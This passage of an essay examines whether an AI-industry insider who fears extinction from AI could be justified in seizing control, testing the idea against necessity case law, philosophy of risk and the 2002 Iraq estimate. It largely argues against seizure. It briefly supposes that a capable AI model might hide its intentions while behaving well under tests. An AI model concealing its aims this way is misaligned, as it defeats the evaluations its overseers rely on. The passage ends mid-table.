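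It also supports refusing to take part and going over managers' heads. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the approval. The commission found that the officials who made NASA's final decision didn't know that Thiokol's engineers still objected. If someone had told them, they might have postponed the launch.

An insider could fairly answer that the warnings failed in 1986, and that no commission would be left to learn from an extinction. It would be hard to condemn an engineer who had halted the countdown without permission, and the comparison may justify some rule-breaking by A, such as revealing a confidential test result. But NASA would still have been in charge after an unauthorised halt. It could have examined the engineers' evidence, disciplined whoever was responsible and launched on a warmer day. If A seized control, the people entitled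 to decide could no longer overrule A, even if A turned out to be wrong.

Suppose one of the steadfast views is correct and A should hold a credence of 50%. A's belief about premises 1 and 2, that catastrophe is likely and near, would then be reasonable. A would still need to show that milder measures would fail, that a seizure would work, and that it would do much less harm than it prevented. On the earlier illustrative figures, even a credence of 50% gave only a 32% chance that a seizure would achieve its purpose. A can also disagree with B without imposing that opinion on anyone, whereas a seizure would impose it on B and everyone else. The Challenger engineers had good reason to demand a delay because they were right about the seals, but being right did not entitle them to take over NASA.

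## How much certainty does the legal defence of necessity require?

If someone had been prosecuted for halting Challenger's countdown without permission, they could have pleaded necessity. In most places, they would have needed an honest belief, on reasonable grounds, that disaster was close and that nothing lawful would prevent it. They would not have needed to be certain that a seal was about to fail. Insider A could probably convince a court that A's fear was sincere, but would have much more trouble showing that the danger was imminent, that lawful remedies had run out, and that seizing control would have helped.

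### What a defendant has to believe

Lawyers usually divide the defence into four elements: the defendant faced a grave and imminent danger, had no reasonable lawful alternative, did something that would directly avert the danger, and caused less harm than they avoided. The wording varies by jurisdiction, and the differences matter to someone relying on a disputed forecast.

The Model Penal Code has one of the most lenient standards for what a defendant must believe. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, published it in 1962 as a model for US states to adapt. Section 3.02 covers conduct that a person "believes to be necessary to avoid a harm or evil" to anyone. The belief doesn't have to be reasonable, and the section doesn't mention imminence. But the harm avoided must actually be greater than the harm the broken law exists to prevent, so a defendant can't win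 just by having unusual values. The defence is also unavailable where the legislature plainly meant to exclude it. That could defeat the claim of an insider who tried to take over a government, because legislatures ban such attempts even though the people who make them often believe they are saving the country.

Canadian law is stricter. In Perka v The Queen (1984), smugglers carrying about 33 tons of cannabis from Colombia towards Alaska said that mechanical trouble and bad weather had forced them ashore in Canada. The Supreme Court treated necessity as an excuse for people who have no real choice, which doesn't imply that they acted rightly. It required a situation so pressing that "normal human instincts cry out for action." The court ordered a new trial because the trial judge hadn't properly told the jury to consider whether the smugglers had a lawful way out.

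In R v Latimer (2001), the same court considered the necessity defence of a father who had killed his severely disabled daughter. It held that a defendant may be mistaken about the danger and the alternatives, as long as the belief is honest and reasonable. But the peril must be "on the verge of transpiring and virtually certain to occur." A could therefore reasonably believe that catastrophe has a 50% chance of happening and still fail the test, because A doesn't believe it is virtually certain.

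A's lawyer could reply that the peril is the risk itself, which already exists. A hiker who breaks into an empty cabin during a blizzard may think there is only a 50% chance of freezing to death otherwise, and a court would be very unlikely to convict the hiker for that reason. The reply is reasonable for a break-in, and Latimer should not be read as fixing one probability for every offence. But Latimer concerned a killing, and seizing control is closer in seriousness to a killing than to breaking into a cabin.

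In California, where several leading AI companies have their headquarters, defendants have to prove necessity on the balance of probabilities. Under the state's standard jury instruction, they have to show, among other things, that they acted in an emergency, that they actually believed the act was necessary, and that a reasonable person would have believed it too. They don't have to prove that extinction is more likely than not, so someone who put the danger at 10% could in principle meet the test.

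The California instruction also denies the defence to anyone who substantially contributed to the emergency. This is a problem for A if A spent years building the systems A now wants to stop. A safety researcher could answer this objection better than a chief executive who ordered the model's training, and it wouldn't apply to a protester from outside the industry.

### Is it reckless to ignore informed colleagues?

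Under the Model Penal Code, people who are reckless or negligent in judging their conduct necessary lose the defence, but only against charges for which recklessness or negligence is enough to convict. Suppose A recklessly concludes that seizing a data centre is necessary, and the seizure leads to a guard's death. A couldn't plead necessity to manslaughter, which the Code defines as reckless killing. A could still plead it to theft, which requires a purpose to deprive the owner of property, if A met the defence's other conditions.

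Under the Code, a person is reckless if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and doing so is a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would behave. A person is negligent if they should have noticed such a risk but didn't. Here the risk is that seizing control isn't necessary. B has told A that it isn't, so A cannot plausibly claim not to have noticed the risk.

Even by A's own illustrative estimates, there was a 68% chance that a seizure wouldn't achieve its purpose, which is a substantial risk. Whether that risk is unjustifiable depends on what A could prevent and what the seizure would do to everyone else.

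Disagreeing with colleagues is not reckless in itself. If A asked B for reasons, had other people check the test results and still thought the danger was severe, a court might well decide that A was wrong without being reckless. It would be easier to prove recklessness if A had consulted only people who already agreed with A, or had kept the results from B for fear that B had an innocent explanation for them.

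Under the Code, then, how A handled the disagreement matters more than whether A's estimate was right. But where the law requires a reasonable belief, as in California, A can lose the defence without having been reckless. B's dissent would then help the prosecution, and the worries of A's colleagues the defence.

### Imminence

Suppose A's 50% is spread evenly over five years, or 60 months. The chance of catastrophe in the next month is then

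$$1-0.5^{1/60}\approx 0.011,$$

or about 1.1%. This would be an appalling risk to run every month, but it isn't what judges normally mean by imminent danger. The Canary reported the remarks of a judge who convicted a protester after the protester had compared their own act to the demolition of houses in the Great Fire of London. The judge accepted that necessity can be a defence, but said that the people who pulled down those houses were saving others from immediate danger.

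The comparison is better than the judge allowed. A firebreak only works if people make it before the fire arrives. If the last opportunity to prevent an AI catastrophe comes two years before it, a rule that makes people wait until the danger is immediate would stop them from acting in time. The Model Penal Code leaves room for this argument because it has no separate imminence requirement.

But other people could also act during those two years. Uniacke imagines somebody with an expired driving licence who has called an ambulance for a badly injured person and has to decide how long to wait for it. She regards such decisions as mainly predictions about what is likely to happen. A court can find out afterwards how far away the ambulance was. It would be far harder to establish whether Congress or a foreign government would have stepped in during the two years after A seized control, particularly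 since the seizure would have changed what they did.

### Lawful alternatives and causal effect

United States v. Schoon (1991) is one of the least favourable decisions for people who break the law to change a policy. About 30 people protested against US spending in El Salvador by entering a tax office in Tucson, Arizona, splashing fake blood and obstructing the office's work. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, required defendants to show that they had chosen the lesser evil, acted to prevent imminent harm, reasonably expected their conduct to avert it directly, and had no legal alternative.

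The court then held that necessity can never excuse *indirect* civil disobedience, in which protesters break a law that is not the target of their protest. It reasoned that protesting with fake blood in a tax office was very unlikely to end a war. It also reasoned that Congress could always change the policy, so protesters always had a lawful alternative, even if lobbying Congress would probably fail.

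That last step is open to criticism. In Uniacke's example, the presence of a licensed driver defeats the plea, but the driver wouldn't really be available if they refused to go. A could say the same about a legislature that refuses to act. The court would answer that others have to accept a democratic legislature's decision against something, whereas a driver who refuses has no such authority.

Unlike the Tucson protest, seizing control of an AI company would act on the source of the danger and might stop it. This difference helps A, because the court's reasoning about causal effect would apply less strongly. A would instead face a dispute about whether the seizure would work, and neither side could cite an earlier case.

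### What strong science did for climate protesters

Climate activists have tried to use the defence with much better scientific support than A has. In October 2016, Ken Ward broke into a pipeline facility in Washington State and closed a valve to stop the flow of oil from Canada's tar sands. The trial judge wouldn't let him argue necessity. One jury failed to reach a verdict, and a second convicted him of burglary.

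In State v. Ward (2019), the Washington Court of Appeals overturned Ward's conviction. He had offered expert evidence on climate change and on the history of civil disobedience, and he had spent decades campaigning by lawful means with little success. The court did not decide that he was justified, but it thought a jury could find his beliefs reasonable and should have heard this evidence.

This is the most encouraging of these decisions for A, because it lets a jury consider the failure of past lawful efforts. But it would help an insider only if they had first made a serious attempt at lawful remedies. Ward had evidence of decades of failed lawful campaigning, while an AI insider who expects catastrophe within five years might have only months of failed warnings to cite.

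Other activists closed pipeline valves in several states on the same day as Ward. Judges in North Dakota and Montana refused to allow the defence, and juries convicted. A Minnesota judge allowed the defence but acquitted the defendants before they could present it, for lack of evidence that they had damaged the pipeline. The science was the same in all these cases, so it can't explain the different results.

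English judges have sometimes kept climate science out of the courtroom. Prospect's *Sending climate protesters to prison shows the law is an ass* describes how Judge Silas Reid frequently told environmental protesters not to mention climate change as their motive. He thought they wanted the jury to judge them "in a moral way rather than in a legal way", and jailed defendants who disobeyed. In September 2026, according to Just Stop Oil (2026), another judge ruled out two related defences before the trial of two activists who had sprayed paint on an Oxford library. One was belief in consent, which claims that the owner would have agreed to the damage if they had known the circumstances. An insider seizing control might similarly think that humanity would agree if it knew the circumstances.

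Juries still acquit protesters. Extinction Rebellion UK's *Jury declares protestors not guilty of conspiracy in “Victory for common sense”* (2026) reported that a jury had cleared five activists of conspiring to smash the windows of Rupert Murdoch's newspaper headquarters in London. English juries don't give reasons, so such a verdict can't show that the jurors accepted a necessity defence.

These cases suggest that expert agreement about a danger isn't enough for the defence. Nearly all climate scientists accept that burning fossil fuels is heating the planet, but protesters who relied on this consensus still usually lost on imminence, alternatives or causal effect. If all of A's colleagues came to share A's 50% estimate, A would have a stronger case that the danger is real, but A's case on the other three requirements would be much the same.

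### An insider's claim: R v Shayler

Unlike most of the protesters, David Shayler had inside knowledge. He was a former officer of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, who gave secret documents to a newspaper in 1997. He said he was exposing failings that had put lives at risk. In R v Shayler (2001), the English Court of Appeal accepted that necessity might in principle be available to someone charged with disclosing official secrets. But Shayler couldn't identify a specific, imminent threat that his disclosures would avert, or say precisely enough whom he was protecting. A general belief that a badly run agency endangered the public was too vague.

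The House of Lords dismissed his further appeal in 2002 without deciding how far the defence extends. In considering his separate free speech argument, it listed officials he could have approached, from a counsellor for security staff to government ministers. He could also have asked for permission to publish and challenged a refusal in court.

Insider knowledge therefore both helps and harms a necessity claim. A knows things about unreleased models that make A's fear more reasonable, and can name a particular system and test. But A also has more people to tell than a member of the public, including directors, safety staff and regulators. In 2025 California passed a law protecting employees of leading AI developers who report catastrophic risks. If those channels fail, A can still go to the press, as Shayler did. Shayler lost even though he wanted only unlawful disclosure excused, and A would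 be asking a court to excuse far more.

### The Stop AI trial

A California jury has now heard from an AI expert in the trial of someone who broke the law because they feared human extinction. Stop AI, a small protest group in the San Francisco area, wants to permanently ban the development of AI more capable than people. On 22 February 2025, its members chained and locked the front doors of OpenAI's headquarters and sat in front of them. KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial* quotes one of them, Guido Reichstadter, claiming a "right of necessity" to stop "an imminent threat to our lives." Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired teacher, later said the group believed there was a credible risk of human extinction within one to three years.

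Stop AI had already planned to argue necessity in defence of earlier blockades, on the ground that OpenAI was building something that could kill everyone. Kaufmyn was the first member to stand trial in San Francisco. As she went to court, she told Gazetteer SF that her lawyer, Rose Mishaan, would ask for the necessity defence (*A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*). The group had also tried to make Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testify about the risk. A member of the defence team served him with a subpoena while he was on stage at a San Francisco theatre, but the court threw out the subpoena in December 2025.

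The jury did hear from Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who has warned about AI for years. His testimony was not guaranteed. NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026) reported that in April 2026 a federal judge told lawyers in Elon Musk's civil suit against OpenAI that Russell could not discuss extinction or catastrophe there. That case concerned a dispute between former partners, so the subject was much less relevant to it.

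Kaufmyn's jury convicted her on all four counts: interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with one, unlawful assembly, and refusing to disperse. According to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*, Mishaan said that the judge, Michael Begert, then dismissed the business interference charge because of free speech concerns. He sentenced Kaufmyn to 14 days in jail, and she was due to serve seven. In August 2026, she gave an interview from San Francisco County Jail for Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It’s an Adversary Threatening Humanity*.

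It is less clear whether Begert told the jurors that they could acquit her on grounds of necessity. The Israeli news site ynet (2026) reported that the jury was not persuaded that her fear justified breaking the law, which suggests they considered the question. But Gazetteer SF doesn't mention any such instruction, and neither does the San Francisco District Attorney's announcement, *JURY CONVICTS WOMAN OF TRESPASSING AND INTERFERING WITH BUSINESS AFTER CHAINING DOORS*. If Begert gave no such instruction, the verdict doesn't show whether the jurors shared Kaufmyn's fear, because they had no legal way to act on it.

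If he did give one, the jurors could have rejected the plea without taking any view on extinction. The blockade took place on a Saturday, and KQED noted that OpenAI's offices were closed. Police offered to let the protesters carry on if they moved a few feet to the public pavement. Reichstadter said afterwards that the blockades had "gotten attention around the world", but a lawful protest can also attract attention. Even a juror who put the danger as high as A does could have concluded that chaining an empty building did nothing to reduce it.

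Reichstadter also made a version of the firebreak argument, warning that nobody knows which day will be the last when people can still stop the race to superintelligence. This is a good reason to start acting early, but a much weaker reason to break the law on a given day, since it would apply equally to any other day.

### From a locked door to a seizure of power

None of these defendants tried to take power, and their acts were easy to reverse. Police can cut a chain, and a company can reopen a valve. If courts are this reluctant to excuse such acts, they are very unlikely to excuse a seizure of control. Some of their reluctance, however, is specific to protest. Judges don't want symbolic crimes to turn trials into policy debates, and a seizure of control wouldn't be symbolic. The cases also can't settle whether a seizure would be morally justified, because a court may refuse a defence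 partly for fear of how other people would use it.

Seizing control would also do far greater harm. It might well involve killing people who resisted, and Uniacke notes that necessity has been no defence to murder in English law since Dudley and Stephens. A defendant who pleads necessity also submits to an independent court. Kaufmyn said she was willing to accept the consequences and went to jail, but a group that had taken over a state might choose the judges.

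Under a separate constitutional doctrine, courts have ruled on claims of necessity by people who had already seized control of a state. In July 1977 General Zia-ul-Haq overthrew Pakistan's government during a political crisis and promised elections within 90 days. That November the country's Supreme Court upheld his takeover as a temporary measure justified by necessity, relying partly on his promise to restore constitutional rule. He stayed in power until he died in 1988.

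## How much evidence does a lesser-evil justification require?

Courts usually judge defendants partly by what they could reasonably have believed. A moral judgement can do the same, but it can also take into account facts that nobody knew at the time. Whether expert disagreement matters to a justification for seizing control, and how much, depends on whether that justification relies on reasonable belief or on the facts, known or not.

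### Facts, evidence and beliefs

In *Duty and Doubt*, the philosopher Seth Lazar describes a firefighter deciding whether to start a controlled burn, which clears dry vegetation that could feed a bushfire. If the wind turns towards the town that afternoon, the burn will itself become a bushfire.

An act has *fact-relative* justification if it is right given how things really are. If the wind is going to turn, the firefighter shouldn't start the burn, even if nobody could have known. *Evidence-relative* justification depends on the evidence available to the person acting, so the burn is justified if every forecast was favorable and unjustified if a reliable one predicted that the wind would turn. *Belief-relative* justification depends on what the person believes. Suppose a reliable forecast predicted that the wind would turn, the firefighter misread it as favorable, and the wind didn't turn.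 Starting the burn was justified relative to the facts and to the firefighter's beliefs, but not relative to the evidence.

Whether A has a fact-relative justification depends on whether a catastrophe was coming that only a seizure of control would have stopped, and whether the harm from the seizure would have been acceptable. B's opinion has no bearing on this. Sceptics' actions can still matter, because if regulators who agree with B would refuse to act, their refusal is one of the facts that make premise 3 true.

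B's opinion matters most to evidence-relative justification, because it is part of A's evidence. How much it matters depends on whether conciliationists or their critics are right. On the right-reasons view, A's justification could survive if the evidence in fact supports 50%, while on most other views B's 1% weakens it. A can't avoid this by not asking B. Lazar and Graham (2019) say in *Deontological decision theory and lesser-evil options* that moral philosophers are usually most interested in the probabilities that the evidence supports, or those a reasonable person would have after doing the appropriate research.

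For belief-relative justification, the disagreement matters only if it changes what A believes. If A listens to B and lowers their estimate from 50% to 9%, A has to justify the seizure at 9%, but if A dismisses B as a fool, A can keep using 50%. A stubborn insider would therefore have this kind of justification more easily than an open-minded one, which is a good reason not to rest the necessity claim on it. Belief-relative justification may still affect how harshly we should blame A.

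Lazar and Graham disagree about which kind of justification matters most, and one of them thinks that right and wrong depend entirely on the facts. But both think philosophers need an account of how a conscientious person should act without knowing all the facts. A is in that position before seizing control, so A needs an evidence-relative justification. If A seized control on poor evidence and the danger turned out to be real, A would have been lucky, like the firefighter who misread the forecast.

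### Rights under risk

*Deontologists* think it can be wrong to bring about the best outcome, for example by killing one person to give their organs to five others. They have written mostly about what people may do when they know all the facts, and much less about risk.

Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, warns that theories that give rights absolute priority over everything else can become absurdly demanding or irrelevant to real decisions. A ban on every act with any chance of killing an innocent person would forbid driving to the shops, while a ban only on acts certain to kill would hardly ever apply.

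A compromise would be to set a threshold, such as the criminal courts' standard of proof beyond a reasonable doubt. Lazar, in *In dubious battle*, considers that standard for killing and rejects it in favour of decision theory, which weights an act's possible results by their probabilities. A fixed threshold ignores how much good the act might do, so it would require the same evidence for saving two people as for saving two million.

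Lazar also thinks that risk affects how badly an act wrongs its victim. *Risky Killing* (Lazar 2017) compares two demolitions. In both, a worker called Allie blows up a building for commercial gain and kills Bruce, who was trapped inside. In the first, someone has checked the building, and there is a 1% chance that anybody is inside. In the second, Allie hears a voice that could be a television, and the chance is 80%. Lazar thinks that Allie is more to blame in the second case and also wrongs Bruce more seriously. Many philosophers would say that she is more to blame but wrongs him equally in both cases.

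His first reason is that the riskier demolition is more disrespectful. Suppose Allie is sure to gain $G$, the chance of killing someone is $p$, and she values not killing an innocent person at $V$. Going ahead makes sense to her only if $G \ge pV$, so

$$V\le\frac{G}{p}.$$

If she acts at an 80% risk of killing an innocent person, she values not killing one at no more than 1.25 times her gain. At a 1% risk, she could value it at up to 100 times her gain. Lazar's second reason is that she leaves Bruce's safety much more to luck at 80% than at 1%.

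The same reasoning applies to doubt about whether the victim is *liable*, meaning that they have lost their right against a certain harm because they are responsible for an unjust threat. In another of Lazar's cases, Allie kills a man who seems to be firing a rifle into a crowd but is really holding a camera with a long lens. She wrongs him more if she thought there was an 80% chance he was innocent than if she thought there was a 1% chance. In Lazar's view, the wrong grows faster and faster as the victim's innocence becomes more likely.

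He simplifies this to a straight line when he puts numbers on it. Deliberately killing an innocent person scores 100 if the killer was certain they were innocent and 50 if the killer was certain they were liable. Killing someone who really is liable scores zero. If $q$ is the probability that the victim isn't liable, the expected wrong is

$$q(50+50q).$$

Lazar says his argument covers other harms as well as killing. Almost everyone who would lose their say if A seized control has done nothing to create the danger, so for them $q$ is about 1 and the wrong counts in full. A might argue that the directors of an AI company are an exception, but whether they are responsible for an unjust threat depends partly on the forecast that A and B dispute.

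Suppose a director is liable to coercion only if the company is heading for catastrophe. At A's original credence of 50%, the expected wrong of coercing the director is 37.5 on Lazar's scale. If A averages with B, the probability $q$ that the director is not liable rises to 0.745, and the expected wrong rises to about 65. If A uses the geometric mean instead, the expected wrong is about 87. B's disagreement would therefore weaken A's case in two ways, by making catastrophe less likely and by making it more likely that the people A would coerce are innocent.

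A could reply that imposing a risk is enough to make someone liable. In *Justifying Harm*, David Rodin (2011) thinks it permissible to use even lethal force to stop someone playing Russian roulette with another person, even if only one of the gun's ten chambers is loaded. Even if B is right, the company is imposing a 1% risk of killing everyone. This is a serious reply, but the roulette player has no defensible reason for pulling the trigger, while a director may reasonably believe that the company is making AI safer. Rodin also treats necessity as part of liability, so nobody is liable to coercion if a regulator's order would be enough, and A would still have to establish premise 3. The reply also doesn't apply to the rest of the public, who aren't imposing the risk.

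### May, but need not

Many deontologists think that a bystander may divert the trolley to save five people but doesn't have to. Lazar and Graham call this a *lesser-evil option*, and it causes trouble for decision theory. In its simplest form, the theory tells people to choose the act $a$ with the highest score for

$$S(a)=\sum_s P(s\mid a)\,w(a,s),$$

where $P(s\mid a)$ is the probability that the world is in state $s$ if they do $a$, and $w(a,s)$ is how strongly their reasons would then support $a$. If killing one person is a lesser evil than letting five die, diverting the trolley has the higher score. The theory then says that the bystander must divert it.

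Perhaps the bystander may do either because the two choices are roughly equal. Lazar and Graham test this idea by adding risk. Suppose 20 people will die if the bystander does nothing. Pulling one lever would kill one person and save all 20, while pulling another would kill two people and save only five. The bystander doesn't know which lever is which. It seems permissible for the bystander to run a greater risk of pulling the wrong lever than if only five lives had been at stake. But if diverting the trolley is never better than doing nothing, the 15 extra lives give the bystander no more reason to take that risk.

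Their own rule, which they call COST+, makes an act permissible if it meets either of these conditions:

- No other act has more support from the agent's reasons, weighted by probability.
- Every act with more support would impose unreasonable extra expected costs on the agent, would be better only because it benefits the agent, or would impose unreasonable extra expected costs on other people.

People may always do what their reasons support most, given the probabilities. They may also do something less good if the better act would require too great a sacrifice from them or from somebody else. The bystander may leave the trolley alone because diverting it would kill a person who isn't liable to be killed.

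COST+ could allow A to hold back even if seizing control had more support. It probably wouldn't if the alternative were extinction, since Lazar and Graham want the option to hold back to disappear when enough lives are at stake. Helen Frowe goes further and thinks that people must almost always act on a lesser-evil justification. Gordon-Solmon and Pummer reject this view in *Lesser-Evil Justifications*. If Frowe is right, an insider who had the justification would probably have a duty to act on it.

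That makes it more important to know how much evidence A needs for the justification, but COST+ sets no minimum probability. Whether A is justified depends entirely on how heavily A's reasons count on each side. Lazar and Graham admit that they don't know how much risk their bystander may take to save the 20.

### Does A have to be certain?

People may sometimes infringe others' rights without being certain that it is necessary, though a critic of A might deny this. Rodin gives the example of an ordinary rescue. A man rushes to save an infant teetering at the edge of a precipice and knocks over a bystander, whose ribs are painfully bruised. The man can't be certain that the infant would have fallen, or that he will get there in time. He is still justified, though he owes the bystander an apology or some compensation. A rule requiring certainty would forbid this rescue and nearly every other.

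The critic can still argue that a seizure of control is a special case. The bystander's ribs will heal, and the rescuer can make amends. Rodin suggests that we are so reluctant to accept a lesser-evil justification for deliberately killing or gravely injuring someone because people cannot be compensated for some harms. Losing one's say in how one is governed is a different kind of harm, but it could also be permanent. If A's group never gave up power, nobody could make it compensate anyone.

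The number of victims also matters, because a lesser-evil justification has to count the combined harm to everyone affected. Rodin points out that self-defence is different. A person may defend themselves against 50 attackers as well as one, because the attackers' deaths aren't added together when judging whether the defence is proportionate. Seizing control of a state could affect many millions of people, hardly any of whom would be liable to be harmed.

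These considerations support a demanding standard of evidence but not certainty, because they apply to extinction too. Its victims would be innocent and impossible to compensate, and they would include everyone A might coerce. A rule requiring certainty would forbid a seizure even if there were a 99% chance that it was the only way to save them.

A more reasonable standard would require different amounts of evidence for different premises. Even a modest chance of extinction is a reason for drastic action of some kind, so premise 1 may not need very strong evidence. Premise 3, that nothing milder would work, should need much more, partly because A can often test it by trying something milder, such as going to a regulator. Premise 4 also needs strong evidence, because a seizure would do much of its harm whether or not it prevented anything.

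### Stakes on both sides

Many philosophers think that people need more evidence when a mistake would be worse. Someone who vaguely remembers that a cake contains no nuts may reasonably eat a slice, but should read the label before giving one to a guest with a severe nut allergy. Some philosophers think the higher stakes only raise the evidence needed to act. Others, who accept *pragmatic encroachment*, think they also raise the evidence needed to believe or know that the cake is safe. On both views, the stakes don't change how likely the cake is to contain nuts. Similarly, A might reasonably think that lawful remedies will very probably fail, yet not have enough evidence to treat this as settled when a mistake would be so harmful.

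The cake example is easy because the host loses almost nothing by not offering the guest a slice. A has no comparably safe choice. If A waits for better evidence and the catastrophe happens, the mistake could hardly be worse. In Lazar and Graham's trolley case, the bystander may take a bigger risk to save 20 people than to save five, which also suggests that higher stakes can justify acting on weaker evidence.

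There is still a case for finding out more first, if there is time. Spread evenly over five years, A's 50% chance of catastrophe comes to about 1.1% a month. That is a terrible risk to take for a month's delay, but it could still be worth taking to get an independent check on whether a seizure was necessary, because a mistaken seizure might be impossible to undo. The case for acting on weak evidence is much stronger when no further evidence can arrive in time.

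### The Iraq estimate of October 2002

While the US government was considering invading Iraq, its intelligence agencies produced a joint estimate, *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002). They judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and, if left unchecked, would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade. Most of them thought Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, mainly because it had tried to buy high-strength aluminium tubes that they believed were for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium.

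The Department of Energy, which had the government's main nuclear expertise, thought the tubes probably weren't for Iraq's nuclear programme, but it still agreed, because of other evidence, that Iraq was rebuilding the programme. The State Department's intelligence bureau, INR, dissented more fully. It thought the tubes were most likely for artillery rockets, and that the available evidence was inadequate to show a comprehensive effort to acquire nuclear weapons, though it didn't rule one out.

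Both dissents were mainly undercutting defeaters, since they attacked a reason for believing Iraq had a nuclear programme without showing that it didn't. Suppose an official put the chance of a revived programme at 30% before considering the tubes, and thought Iraq was four times as likely to buy them if it had a programme as if it didn't. The tubes would raise the official's estimate to about 63%. If Iraq was just as likely to buy them without a programme, because it wanted them for rockets, the estimate should go back to 30%.

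It wasn't obvious which experts to believe. *Case Study*, the chapter on Iraq in a presidential commission's 2005 report, reports that the US Army's specialists in conventional weapons judged the tubes a poor choice for rockets. Their opinion made the CIA's analysts more confident that the tubes were for centrifuges. Two more agencies, which specialised in intercepted communications and satellite images, sided with the CIA at a meeting about the estimate. Their support enlarged the majority but probably added little evidence about the tubes.

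After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group searched for the weapons and concluded that Iraq had not tried to rebuild its ability to make nuclear weapons after 1991, and that rockets were the best explanation for the tubes. Even INR had believed that Iraq was making at least a limited nuclear effort. The Energy Department had believed in a revived programme partly because of reporting about African uranium, and the agencies later withdrew the reports about Niger because they rested on forged documents. Agreement among experts did not guarantee good evidence either. The estimate's key judgements record no dissent from the claim that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, yet the Survey Group found no biological stockpiles and no substantial chemical ones.

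Those who believed in the nuclear programme had a reasonable reply to the dissenters. After the 1991 Gulf War, the agencies learned that Iraq's earlier programme was far more advanced than any of them had thought, so a lack of clear evidence had misled them before. The estimate also warned that Iraq could make a weapon within months to a year if it obtained nuclear material from abroad.

The commission accepted that suspicion of Iraq was reasonable, but found that analysts had begun to demand proof that Iraq did *not* have the weapons, and had built a theory that "almost could not be disproved." For example, the tubes matched the size and material of rocket tubes that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996, but the CIA told policymakers that the rocket explanation was probably a "cover story".

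A could make the same mistake by treating a model's bad behaviour as proof of danger and its good behaviour as proof that it is hiding something. The suspicion might be right, since a capable system could have reasons to hide its intentions. But if A counts every possible result as confirmation, neither tests nor B's dissent can correct A's estimate.

In October 2002, the tubes dispute was a good reason to wait for inspectors to return to Iraq, which they had left in 1998. Most agencies didn't expect Iraq to have a nuclear weapon before 2007 unless it got material from abroad. Inspections resumed on 27 November. In January 2003, Mohamed ElBaradei, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told the Security Council that, with Iraq's cooperation, his inspectors should be able to give credible assurance "within the next few months" that Iraq had no nuclear programme (UN News, *IAEA chief*,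 2003).

On 7 March, according to the United Nations, ElBaradei reported that three months of inspections had produced no evidence of a revived programme and no indication that Iraq had tried to import tubes for centrifuges. The inspectors left on 17 March, according to UN News' *IAEA should return to Iraq as soon as possible, Security Council told*. The invasion began later that week.

The dissent weakened the evidence-relative case for war on nuclear grounds, because it cast doubt on what most agencies called "compelling evidence" just before inspectors could check it. It didn't make it unreasonable to worry about an Iraqi bomb in October, and it didn't affect the other arguments for war, including those about chemical weapons. By March the evidence-relative nuclear case was much weaker, because the inspectors had gathered new evidence. This would be true even if Iraq had hidden a programme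 from them. An official who still sincerely believed in the programme might have had a belief-relative justification on this point, but there was no fact-relative one.

Evidence-relative justification also depends on whose evidence is used. The CIA told senior policymakers that the agencies disagreed about the tubes. But according to the Institute for Science and International Security (ISIS 2003), senior officials spoke as if nobody disagreed when they first discussed the tubes publicly in September 2002. People who heard only those statements could reasonably have been more confident in the nuclear case than the officials could.

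The US government had the authority under its own laws to decide whether to go to war, and its agencies put their dissents in writing for the people making that decision. Insider A would have no such authority and would personally decide which colleagues to consult and how seriously to take them. But A may also have less time than the US government did, since most agencies thought an Iraqi bomb was years away and the inspectors were asking for months more. If no test could settle A's argument with B before the danger arrived, A would have to decide what a disputed probability could justify.

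## Can a disputed chance of extinction be enough?

A's best reply to B may be that they don't need to settle their argument. Suppose A gives up the 50% and argues from 10%, which many informed people could accept. Hubinger's minimum is 10% within a decade, and some surveys have produced the same figure, though usually for a longer period or a smaller disaster. If police think there is a 10% chance that a bomb will go off in a theatre, they clear the building and carry out anyone who refuses to leave, without waiting for sceptics in the audience to agree that the chance is 50%. A would say that 10% is enough when everybody's life is at stake, so disagreement about the exact figure doesn't matter.

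Counting future people makes the argument stronger still. Many theories of value imply that even small reductions in existential risk, meaning risk to the entire future of humanity, have enormous expected value, according to Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. One of his more conservative estimates puts the loss at over $10^{16}$ lives. Lowering the risk by a millionth of one percentage point would then be worth at least

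$$10^{16}\times 10^{-8}=10^{8}$$

lives, or a hundred million. By that arithmetic, B's 1% would be more than enough to justify drastic action.

### What the seizure has to achieve

So far the argument counts only what a seizure of control might prevent. A fair comparison also needs the harm it would do and the risk that would remain afterwards. Let

- $p$ be the probability of catastrophe under the best lawful alternative;
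- $q$ be the probability of catastrophe after an attempted seizure, whether or not the attempt succeeds;
- $L$ be the expected harm of the attempt as a fraction of the harm of the catastrophe, leaving out anything already counted in $q$;
- $k$ be the extra weight given to harm that infringes people's rights, where $k$ is at least 1.

If the catastrophe counts as 1, the expected harm of the lawful course is $p$ and the weighted expected harm of the seizure is $q+kL$. The seizure passes only if

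$$p-q>k\times L.$$

Clearing the theatre passes easily. It removes nearly all of the risk to the audience, and the harm it does is a spoiled evening. (The police are also entitled to give the order, which this condition doesn't cover.)

Someone who judges acts only by their results would set $k$ at 1. Most deontologists would set it higher, and a few would say that no weight is high enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* describes a middle position called threshold deontology, on which people must respect rights until the consequences of doing so become terrible enough. In its sliding-scale form, a worse wrong needs a bigger disaster to justify it, which matches $k\times L$. Zamir and Medina's *Law, Economics, and Morality* likewise proposes mathematical functions for deciding when enough good is at stake to override a moral constraint.

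Suppose a seizure would remove 40% of the risk and $L$ is 0.1. The earlier illustration implied a 64% reduction, but that figure left out catastrophes the seizure itself might cause. An $L$ of 0.1 could represent a 10% chance of a permanent tyranny as bad as extinction, or the certainty of one a tenth as bad. The table uses A's and B's own estimates, the two figures they might reach by pooling those estimates, and the 10% that A hoped everyone could accept.

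| Risk under the lawful course | Reduction, $p-q$ | $k=1$ (needs over 0.10) | $k=3$ (needs over 0.30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's 50% | 0.20 | Passes | Fails |
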